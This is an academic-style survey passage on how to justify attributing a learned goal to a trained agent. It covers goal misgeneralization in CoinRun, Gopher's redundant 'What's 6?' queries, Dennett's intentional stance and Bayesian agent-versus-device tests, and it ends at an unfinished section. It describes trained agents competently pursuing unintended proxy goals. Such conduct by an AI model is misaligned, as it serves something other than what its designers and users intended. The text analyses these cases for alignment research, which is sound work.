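# Behavioral and Mechanistic Criteria for Attributing a Learned Goal to a Trained Agent

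## One training reward, several possible goals

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained artificial agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to bring about something other than what its designers wanted. The standard example is a video-game character trained on levels with a coin at the far end. When experimenters move the coin, the character dodges every enemy, runs past the coin and stops where the coin used to be. The term implies that the agent has a goal and that the goal is the wrong one. Researchers disagree about what is needed to support that claim, because a habit of running to the right could produce much the same behavior.

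### How such agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Its policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does. In the game discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels of the screen and outputs a move. An episode is one attempt at one level, from the start to success, death or the time limit.

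Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the reward summed over an episode. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the return of policy π in level θ under a reward function R is

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

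Many agents of this kind have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates the future reward from the current state, and training uses that estimate to determine whether the actor's actions turned out better or worse than expected. Both parts can go wrong in a new situation, possibly in different ways.

### The coin at the end of the level

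Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the game, CoinRun, to measure how far agents overfit to the levels they train on. A generator supplies as many levels as the experimenter wants. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them that kill the character on collision. The coin is the only source of reward, and the level ends when the character collects it, when the character dies, or after 1,000 steps. The designers stated that the intended goal is to collect the coin.

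Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to test what an agent pursues. In their version, the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random reachable places. This is a distribution shift, a difference between training and testing situations. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned "move right", although the reward was for "move to the coin". They call "move to the coin" the intended objective and "move right" the behavioral objective, meaning the reward function that an agent's behavior appears to optimize.

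How thoroughly did it ignore the coin? Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, retrained such an agent and ran it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which sounds respectable until one looks at their baseline. A fixed rule that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. (Theirs is a company paper that promotes the company's own algorithm, and its scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two percentages are best compared with each other.)

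Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten training runs and, as a check, made the coin invisible. The agent's reward stayed nearly the same, which suggests that it picked up coins by bumping into them on the way. However, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin entirely would run past it to the end, and their own agent did so less often, so the coin may have had some weak influence.

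### Why the training reward could not settle the matter

Let R give a reward of 10 for touching the coin, and let R′ give 10 for reaching the right-hand end. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so any policy receives the same reward under both. The learning algorithm learns only from these rewards, so it makes the same adjustments whichever of the two the designers had in mind. This remains true even with 100,000 such levels.

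Abdel Sadek and colleagues give this tie a definition. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy goal, a different goal that earns high reward in training because it coincides there with the intended one. A level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

If every policy that is best for the proxy goal on a level is also best for the intended goal, training on that level can never discourage perfect pursuit of the proxy.

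They also prove that including a few levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough to rule out a policy that follows the proxy. Suppose these levels make up a fraction α of the training set, and all returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training is never perfect and leaves some small shortfall ε. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with the proxy-following policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does is an empirical question. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

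There are also more than two candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues concede that "go to the tall wall" fits the CoinRun training levels as well as "go right" does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had earlier described a hypothetical agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things are equivalent in those mazes, but they differ in a maze with a blue door and some other red object. The problem can also arise outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict either correctness or what the human engineer would say, and these differ for adversarial code that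 fools the engineer.

None of these cases involves a mistaken reward. Shah and colleagues use this to distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. In CoinRun, the feedback given in training was correct but consistent with several goals.

When several goals fit the same training reward, Shah and colleagues attribute which one the agent learns to the inductive biases of the network and its training (built-in leanings toward some solutions over others) and to chance, such as the random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular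 objects in mazes, then tested them in mazes with two objects. Shape tended to influence these agents' choices more than color did. The training objective did not constrain choices between unfamiliar pairs, but the choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Behavior in new situations can therefore be orderly even when the reward did not determine that order, and one still has to say what the order consists of.

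### Three descriptions of one run

Langosco and colleagues favor describing the CoinRun agent as having learned a proxy goal. On this view, the agent makes its moves because they lead to a particular outcome, which is being at the right-hand end of the level (or as far right as possible).

A heuristic is a rule that links a cue to an action, regardless of what the action brings about. An example would be "press right, and jump when an obstacle is near." Hubinger and colleagues give the example of plants, which carry out heuristics that evolution selected because they worked, but which are not trying to achieve anything. Training could select a rule for running and jumping in the same way, and the rule would look purposeful as long as the levels resembled the training levels.

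The remaining description is a capability failure, in which the agent does badly because its skills no longer work. Some cases are clear. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's visual input upside down in another game, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent. Langosco and colleagues' slides on their paper give altered image contrast as the CoinRun counterpart. But an agent can lose one skill and keep the others. Perhaps the network learned to detect "coin next to end wall" and cannot make out a coin on a ledge halfway along. Such an agent might run to the end because coins have always been there. Langosco and colleagues come close to this description in their introduction, where they write that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in another position.

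All three descriptions predict the main result, that the agent passes the coin and runs to the end. They also predict the result of the invisible-coin check, since under each of them a coin in an unfamiliar place makes no difference to the agent. Their predictions differ in other situations. The entries below are deductions from the descriptions, not experimental results.

| Situation | Proxy goal: reach the right-hand end | Heuristic: press right, jump at obstacles | Capability failure: cannot recognize a coin away from its usual place |
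|---|---|---|---|
| A dead end blocks the way, and the only route to the right-hand end first leads back left | Turns back and takes the route | Stays at the dead end, pressing right and jumping | Turns back, since the coin's usual place lies beyond |
| The coin lies on a side ledge with a copy of the end wall behind it | Passes the ledge | Passes the ledge | Climbs to the coin |
| The agent arrives at the right-hand end and there is no coin | Has no reason to go further | Keeps pressing right and jumping | May search, or stall |

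Even these tests can be disputed. An agent that stays at the dead end might have the goal but lack the skill of turning back. Cobbe and colleagues mention retracing one's steps as a feature of a separate, harder game, so a plain CoinRun agent may have had little practice at it. An agent that climbs the side ledge might be seeking walls rather than coins. Each prediction depends on the details of a goal description, and a defender of any of the three descriptions can change those details.

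Armstrong and colleagues report an episode that fits the last row. Their agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent. They take this as clear evidence that the agent follows a reward for getting to the right. They do not consider the rule "press right and jump", which also predicts the endless jumping, and arguably predicts it better, since the agent had already met any goal of reaching the end. A goal of moving as far right as possible would fit too. Langosco and colleagues tested that possibility with an end wall that the agent could pass through.

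### Where the distinction came from

The idea that a system can fail in two ways is older than the CoinRun result. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished benign from malign failures of generalization in 2018. Hubinger and colleagues gave the idea its widely adopted form, that outside its training situations, an agent's capabilities might generalize while its objective does not. They were concerned with learned optimizers, networks that internally search for actions that score well on an objective they store.

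Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, a note that grew out of the same work, proposed treating robustness as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. On this view, a system that breaks in a new situation may do less harm than one that competently pursues the wrong objective. Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either quantity. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, named the two properties. An agent is capability robust if it still performs well on its behavioral objective in new situations, and objective robust if the best policy for that behavioral objective is acceptable under the training objective.

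A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that the two kinds of robustness could be clearly separated, and expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity. Another difficulty, raised in the discussion under Mikulik's note, is that any loss of skill can be redescribed as a change of goal unless further information rules this out. If we assume that a robot that plans badly is planning perfectly, we will infer some strange goal that its clumsy behavior serves perfectly. A sensible reply in the same discussion is that people often do have such information, for instance from seeing how the system responds to additional training.

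*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, described the first experiments using the older term "objective robustness failures". In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues switched to "goal misgeneralization", a term they credit to Rohin Shah, partly to avoid confusion with misspecified rewards and partly so that one phenomenon would not have two names. They also tied the phenomenon less closely to learned optimizers, saying that it can occur without any internal search and that their experiments do not demonstrate such search. The new name therefore includes the word "goal" without making a claim about the agent's internal workings. This leaves open what "goal" means for a network that runs to the right, and what evidence would justify saying that it learned a proxy goal rather than a heuristic, or that it lost a capability.

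## Calling behavior consistent with a goal

Perhaps the least demanding standard is that an agent has learned a goal if it behaves as though it were pursuing that goal. Shah and colleagues used such a standard to define goal misgeneralization. The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose own version is stricter.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further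 those desires in light of those beliefs.

Under Dennett's intentional stance, one assumes by default that a system believes every relevant truth its experience has made available and desires what is good for it. Attributing an odd desire or a false belief requires an explanation of how the system acquired it. Dennett does not discuss the game CoinRun, but training in it could provide such an explanation in two ways. The agent may have come to want the right-hand end of the level, or it may want the coin and believe, falsely in the test levels, that coins are always at the end. In both cases, it runs past the coin. Because the stance assigns beliefs and desires together, one can often attribute a different desire and still explain the same behavior by also attributing a different belief.

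The intentional stance works on people, clams, chess programs and, a little, on thermostats. An electrician once applied it to lightning, telling Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked. In an earlier formulation, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett allowed that a computer could be an intentional system whether or not it really had thoughts or desires. In *True Believers* he drops this distinction between real believers and useful metaphors. To have beliefs and desires, a system only needs to behave in ways that the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity, and its beliefs are those that occur in the most predictive interpretation.

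Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance would make anything a believer, since even a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance gave us no predictive power that we lacked before.

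Dennett argues that having beliefs does not depend on how clever the observer is, though his account may seem to imply that it does. He considers Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which Martians can predict every human movement from physics alone and have no use for talk of beliefs. Dennett answers that these Martians could foresee the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares, yet fail to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. It is a fact about the world that all those movements serve one purpose, whether or not anyone needs that fact for prediction.

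*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for when such a grouping is more than a useful fiction. Its example is a picture of 900 dots, printed as ten black, ten white, and so on, with some random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, ..." takes fewer bits if there are few exceptions. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description. If there are too many errors, no description is shorter, so there is no real pattern.

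Dennett applies the test to a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. One can predict the computer by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move. The chess prediction will sometimes fail, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less calculation. Dennett thinks talk of beliefs and desires has the same standing as this chess description. He also accepts, as many realists would not, that two interpretations of one person may both predict well over the long run yet disagree about crucial cases, and that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

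None of this commits Dennett to a particular mechanism. He regards it as a separate empirical question whether the pattern in behavior comes from a matching pattern inside the head. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* points out that the stance is not behaviorism, because it ascribes beliefs and desires on the basis of behavior and circumstances. The paper also notes that checking the ascription may take knowledge of the system's structure, because nobody can observe everything a system would do.

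### Train goals and test goals

Shah and colleagues give a simpler definition, in which a model's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behavior as performing the corresponding task well there, without further tuning. Being capable of the task is a weaker condition, because it allows some quick tuning first. A train goal is one that the behavior is consistent with in the training situations, and a test goal is one that it is consistent with in the test situations. A model can have several of each. The CoinRun agent's train goals include getting the coin, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the tall wall. When experimenters move the coin, the agent's test goals include the last two but not getting the coin.

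Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent only if its behavior achieves a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. An agent that gets stuck in a corner does not qualify, because it fails at the intended task and doesn't succeed at any other non-trivial one. An agent can have a goal in this sense without representing it internally or desiring it.

Dennett asks whether treating a system as an agent helps us predict what it will do. Shah and colleagues' definition of consistency requires only that the model score well, which one can compute afterwards. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also replaces prediction with consistency, but defines consistency much more strictly. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a task in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. To be consistent with solving a given POMDP, a system must have an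 internal state that encodes beliefs about the hidden facts, update those beliefs according to Bayes' rule, and act optimally given its beliefs and the goal.

### Every policy is optimal for something

The trouble with a purely outward standard is that some goal fits any behavior at all. The argument is short:

1. For any policy, one can write down a reward function that pays for exactly what the policy does.
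2. The policy earns the highest possible return under that reward function.
3. A policy that earns the highest possible return performs the corresponding task well, so its behavior is consistent with the goal of performing that task.
4. Therefore every policy is consistent with some goal, and the fact that a policy is consistent with some goal does not set it apart from any other.

For a policy π that always picks the same action in the same state, the reward function in the first premise is

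$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Rohin Shah, the first author of the definition, had made a similar argument about expected utility, the quantity that an ideally rational agent maximizes. As *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* reconstructs his argument, any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make behavior goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function might return 1 for whatever it actually does.

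McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, interpret systems with inputs and outputs as having states that combine something like beliefs with something like desires. They prove that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. Such an interpretation can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic. This agrees with the formula above, because if a policy chooses randomly between two actions, any reward that makes it optimal must make both actions equally good, and many other policies are then optimal too.

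An invented example shows the construction at work. Three rooms stand in a row, and at each step an agent goes left or right. Going left in the left-hand room, or right in the right-hand room, means bumping into a wall and staying put. Consider two policies:

| Room | Runner | Shuttler |
|---|---|---|
| Left | goes right | goes right |
| Middle | goes right | goes left |
| Right | goes right (stays) | goes right (stays) |

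The runner looks as if it wants to be in the right-hand room. The shuttler goes back and forth between the left and middle rooms, unless it starts on the right, where it stays. Nobody would naturally credit the shuttler with a goal, yet it is the more successful agent under a reward designed to fit its behavior. It earns 1 at every step, for a total of 10 with a discount γ of 0.9, the most that any policy can earn. Under the same reward, a runner that starts on the left makes one wrong move, in the middle room, and gets only 9.1.

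The objection shows only that we cannot infer "this agent has a goal" from "some goal fits this behavior". Experimenters can still test claims about a particular goal. For example, they can find out that the runner's behavior is consistent with the goal of being in the right-hand room and that the shuttler's is not. The usual remedies restrict which goals may count.

### Ruling out made-to-order goals

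Shah and colleagues' requirement that the task be non-trivial is one such restriction, but it needs a definition of "trivial." If a trivial task is one that nearly any policy performs well, the reward made to fit the shuttler is not trivial, because only the shuttler's choices earn the full amount from every starting room. The problem with that reward seems to be that someone copied it from the policy.

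One could instead allow rewards only for outcomes, here the room the agent arrives in, and not for the moves themselves. This excludes the shuttler. It leaves the left room for the middle, goes from the middle to the left when it could go right, and stays in the right room when it could go to the middle. If these are all best choices, then, counting the rewards that follow, the middle is at least as good as the left, the left at least as good as the right, and the right at least as good as the middle. All three must then be equally good, which is possible only if every room gives the same reward, and then any policy is optimal. The *Comment* calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behavior. The circle in the shuttler's choices suggests what that connection might be.

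Still, the restriction excludes very little. There are eight ways to assign "left" or "right" to three rooms, and six of them are optimal for some reward that distinguishes between rooms. Those six are always going left, always going right, two ways of visiting the middle as often as possible, and two ways of keeping out of it. The restriction excludes only the shuttler and its mirror image. It also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the description of a state includes the last move, rewarding the agent for arriving by the right move makes the shuttler optimal again.

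*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a different filter, the "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that are otherwise disparate. The condition is meant to exclude thermostats, and it also excludes reward functions constructed to fit the observed behavior, since these only list the agent's moves. But applying it requires judging which episodes are otherwise disparate. In CoinRun, running along a floor and jumping over an obstacle are different movements, and the goal of reaching the end unifies them. The rule "press right, and jump when an obstacle is near" also unifies them, though less well.

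A preference for simple goals has a similar problem. Dennett's test for real patterns suggests checking whether a goal can be described more briefly than the moves it explains. A reward made to fit the agent's moves takes about as long to describe as the moves themselves, while "be in the right-hand room" stays short however many rooms there are. But "always go right" is just as short, so this preference rules out artificial goals without ruling out the heuristic, which is the rival explanation that matters in practice.

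The length of a description also depends on its vocabulary. Dennett considers someone who gives each picture a one-letter name and claims to have compressed it. He replies that a general system with names for all possible 900-dot pictures would need names 900 bits long. No agreed general vocabulary exists for the goals of video-game agents, so it is hard to say whether "go to the tall wall" is simpler than "go right". *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a summary of a discussion about CoinRun, raises the possibility that training contains an implicit Occam's razor that selects simple goals. Simplicity would then be evidence about what the agent learned, as well as a convenience for the observer. But it would have to be simplicity relative to the network and its training. The maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line followed color over shape, and few people would have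 called color the simpler goal beforehand.

Requiring success across many environments looks more promising. If the shuttler starts on the left, it never enters the right-hand room, so its behavior is consistent with the goal of staying out of that room. If it starts on the right, it never leaves, which refutes that goal. Each added environment is another chance to refute a named goal. But this works only if the experimenter names the goal beforehand and keeps it. Otherwise, the experimenter can always extend a made-to-order reward to fit what the agent does in new environments. Shah and colleagues define consistency relative to a setting, so their definition alone does not prevent an experimenter from naming a new goal for each setting.

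The experimenter also chooses the environments, and often redesigns them until the behavior looks purposeful. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* recounts how Shah and colleagues arrived at their cases. In one gridworld game, an early agent seemed to move somewhat randomly, so they adjusted the game until they got cleaner results. This is a reasonable way to find examples of a phenomenon, but the examples cannot show how often trained agents behave consistently with any recognizable goal.

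### The model that asked "What's 6?"

Most of these remedies work less well for an experiment that Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. They had Gopher, a large language model, evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, for which it first had to ask the user for the values of the unknowns. The training consisted of ten examples in the prompt, each with exactly two unknowns. This is few-shot learning, in which the model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

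They then tested Gopher on expressions with no unknowns, one unknown and three unknowns. It generalized correctly to expressions with one or three, but when there were none it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" It always queried the user at least once before answering.

Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization. A skeptic would say that a text predictor continued a dialogue in the style of the examples, which all had a question after the expression. The entries below are the numbers of questions expected under four descriptions, deduced from the descriptions themselves.

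| Description of the model | No unknowns | One | Two (as in the prompt) | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: evaluate the expression, asking only for what is missing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rule: ask two questions, as in the examples, then answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal: query the user at least once and evaluate the expression | 1 or more | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rule: open with a question, continue while a value is missing, then answer | 1 or more | 1 | 2 | 3 |

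The results rule out the intended goal and the crudest kind of copying, the latter because the model adapted to one and three unknowns. They are consistent with both of the last two rows.

Shah and colleagues do not apply the remedies above to this case, but one can. Querying the user at least once is a trivial task, since a program that opened every conversation by printing "What's 6?" would perform it perfectly. Evaluating the expression correctly is harder, but that is part of the intended goal, and the part that makes the learned goal wrong takes no skill. Querying is also not clearly an outcome. It is the model's own action, much like pressing right, unless one redescribes the goal as getting the user to supply a value. Simplicity does not favor the goal over the rule, because each takes one line to state. The test environments differ only in the number of unknowns, and the goal and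 the rule lead to the same predictions in all of them.

The history of the experiment gives some support to attributing a goal. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the experimenters began with the idea that a model might learn to value gathering information for its own sake. They turned this into the arithmetic task, and it worked immediately. So they had a goal in mind before they saw the behavior, unlike in the lectern example. However, the user's answer to "What's 6?" gives the model no information it lacked, so the result fits the goal they first imagined, finding things out, less well than it fits a goal of asking questions. Someone who expected the model to copy the structure of the dialogue could also have predicted this result.

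In another case from the same account, the judgment depended heavily on the experimenters' impression. They suspected that a model that had summarized news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and might then invent facts when summarizing essays that have none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but they left the case out of the paper because their overall impression was "it does weird stuff", not that the model competently pursued a misgeneralized goal. Presumably they judged Gopher differently because it asked its questions so regularly, but a rule can produce regular behavior as easily as a goal can.

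By Shah and colleagues' definition, Gopher's behavior is consistent with a goal of querying the user at least once, if the task counts as non-trivial. On Dennett's view, the attribution must also yield predictions that the dialogue rule does not, and it yields none for expressions with zero to three unknowns. One could look for such predictions by changing the dialogue so that the user volunteers a value for every number and letter before the model's first turn, or so that the instructions route all questions through a separate form. If the model went out of its way to ask anyway, it would be hard to describe it as copying the examples. If it just answered, the case for a goal of asking would be much weaker.

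## Testing whether a goal predicts behavior better than a fixed rule

In the Gopher experiment, the goal and the dialogue rule predicted the same questions, so the results could not favor either. When two descriptions make different predictions, an observer can turn each into a probability model and see which one gave the observed behavior the higher probability. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used this idea to calculate, from a record of what a system did, the probability that the system is an agent.

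Orseau and colleagues use "agent" for a system described by the function it optimizes and "device" for a system described directly by its input-output rule. Neither description makes a claim about the system's internal workings. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. The device description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, so it is much shorter to describe the network as an agent that optimizes for winning at Go. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

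### Agents and devices

The comparison has four steps:

1. List the goals the system might have, each written as a utility function u with a prior weight $w_u$. For each goal, work out the best actions in every situation. Assume that the system takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and average over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. This gives $\pi_u(y\mid x)$, the probability of the actions y, given the observations x, if the system has goal u.
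2. Add up the goals according to their weights. Statisticians call such a weighted sum a mixture:
$$M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$
3. Do the same for input-output rules d with prior weights $w_d$:
$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x)$$
4. Give agents and devices even odds in advance, and apply Bayes' rule:
$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

The weights answer the objection that every behavior fits some goal. If the list includes a goal tailored to each possible behavior, each of those goals can get only a tiny weight, so a perfect fit counts for very little.

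Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered around a grid with four colored balloons, each of which was a possible goal. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which makes 24 combinations. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the two mixture probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

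| What the triangle did | Agent | Device | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 11.31 | 18.16 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 72.04 | 83.53 | Agent |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 37.48 | 18.01 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 45.55 | 20.09 | Device |
| Made 100 random moves | 144.11 | 141.64 | Device |

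The last row shows that a "device" result can be very weak. Guessing each move at random among four would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6. Both mixtures did worse than that, and the device mixture won only because its score was slightly better than the other's.

### Using the comparison to define goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition on this method. Write τ for a trajectory (the sequence of situations and actions in one episode), η for the prior weights, and $p_{\rm agt}$ and $p_{\rm dev}$ for the two mixtures:

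$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

Their Definition 2.1 sets two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The policy must earn little reward in the test environment, and its trajectories there must, on average, be more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture ($p_{\rm agt}(\tau)>p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$). To infer which goal the policy is pursuing, one multiplies each goal's prior weight by the trajectory's probability under that goal and compares the products. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the behavior fit a goal, while this one also requires that a goal predict the behavior better than a fixed rule does.

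Orseau checked this definition on a 20 × 20 grid, using scripted trajectories rather than trained networks. The in-distribution policy took the shortest path to a fixed goal square. The misgeneralizing policy took the shortest path to that same square after the real goal had moved. The robust policy took the shortest path to the real goal wherever it was. The policy representing capability failure imitated one that had memorized a single route. It moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the memorized route, which it then followed to the goal.

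If a and d are the agent and device scores, and the prior odds are even, Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,a-d}}$$

| Policy | Agent score a | Device score d | Computed probability of "agent" | Published probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999997 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999999 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.047 | 0.0674 |
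| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.999999998 | 0.9999 |

The three high values agree with the published ones if Langosco and colleagues cut them off after four decimals. For the capability failure, the published 0.0674 requires the scores to differ by 2.63, but 72 and 69 differ by 3. If those scores were rounded to whole numbers, the true difference could be between 2 and 4, so rounding can explain the discrepancy.

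This calculation assumes natural logarithms and even prior odds. The paper's appendix specifies uniform priors within each mixture, but not the prior odds between mixtures or the base of the logarithm. It says the calculation follows Orseau and colleagues, who used even odds and natural logarithms. The device score for the capability failure also suggests natural logarithms, because the score for 50 random moves among four options should be about 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, compared with 100 in base 2.

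The method gave the expected answer in all four cases, but with very different strength. The odds were about eight million to one in favor of the misgeneralizing policy being an agent, but only about fourteen to one in favor of the failing policy being a device. The failing policy was also an easy case because it mostly wandered at random. A policy that loses one skill and keeps the rest would be a harder test. A competent heuristic would also count as a device, so Definition 2.1 groups it with capability failures.

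### How the candidates affect the verdict

Suppose a system on an open grid moves right ten times in a row, passing only empty cells. It could have the goal of reaching the square where it ends up, or it could be following a fixed rule to move right. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, which explanation is favored depends heavily on the lists of goals and rules being compared.

Suppose there are four possible goals with equal weight, and one of them is that square. Averaged over error rates, ten correct moves out of ten have probability 1/11. The other three goals add almost nothing, so the goal mixture gives about 1/4 × 1/11, or 0.023. The device mixture starts with no information about what a device does after moving right into an open space, so it gives ten identical moves a probability of 3! × 10!/13!, or 0.0035. The agent description therefore has a probability of 0.87.

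| Change to the lists | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| None: four goals, one of them straight ahead | 0.87 |
| 100 goals, one of them straight ahead | about 0.2 |
| Four goals, none of them straight ahead | at most 0.03 |
| Four goals as at first, but half the device weight goes to the rule "always go right", with the same allowance for errors | about 0.3 |

The moves are the same in every row. Adding goals reduces the weight of the right one, and leaving out the right one is worse. The last row is a small version of the CoinRun dispute. The goal and the rule predict every move equally well there, so more steps to the right would not help, and the answer would settle at one third, which reflects only the weights chosen in advance. Telling the goal and the rule apart would require putting the system somewhere their predictions differ.

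Orseau and colleagues describe a triangle that headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. The device mixture scored 64.5, where lower scores are better. An agent mixture that allowed the goal to change scored 30.3, but one that assumed a single fixed goal scored 92.1. An observer who considered only agents with fixed goals would therefore have classified the triangle as a device.

Including every possible rule does not seem to remove the need for such choices. Orseau and colleagues consider a device mixture of all computer programs, where a program of ℓ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$. One of those programs is an interpreter that takes a goal and works out how to achieve it, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, the length of the interpreter. The evidence for "agent" therefore cannot grow beyond a fixed limit, however long one watches.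 One can penalize programs that take a long time to run, but Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalized for the time spent planning. They suggest compensating by giving goals lower weights, for example $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$ for a goal of ℓ bits. The observer then seems to be adjusting the priors until the verdicts look sensible.

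The choice of inputs also matters in the 20 × 20 grid. The agent model had access to its row and column, while devices could detect only the type of cell they were facing. A device with access to its position could store the right move for each square, and with enough prior weight on that table, it would predict the misgeneralizing policy as well as the goal does.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is of limited practical use, because a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. They computed the mixtures only in the gridworld. For CoinRun they relied on a plausible proxy goal and some follow-up tests, so their best-known example of goal misgeneralization has not been shown to satisfy their formal definition.

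### Measuring how far a goal beats chance

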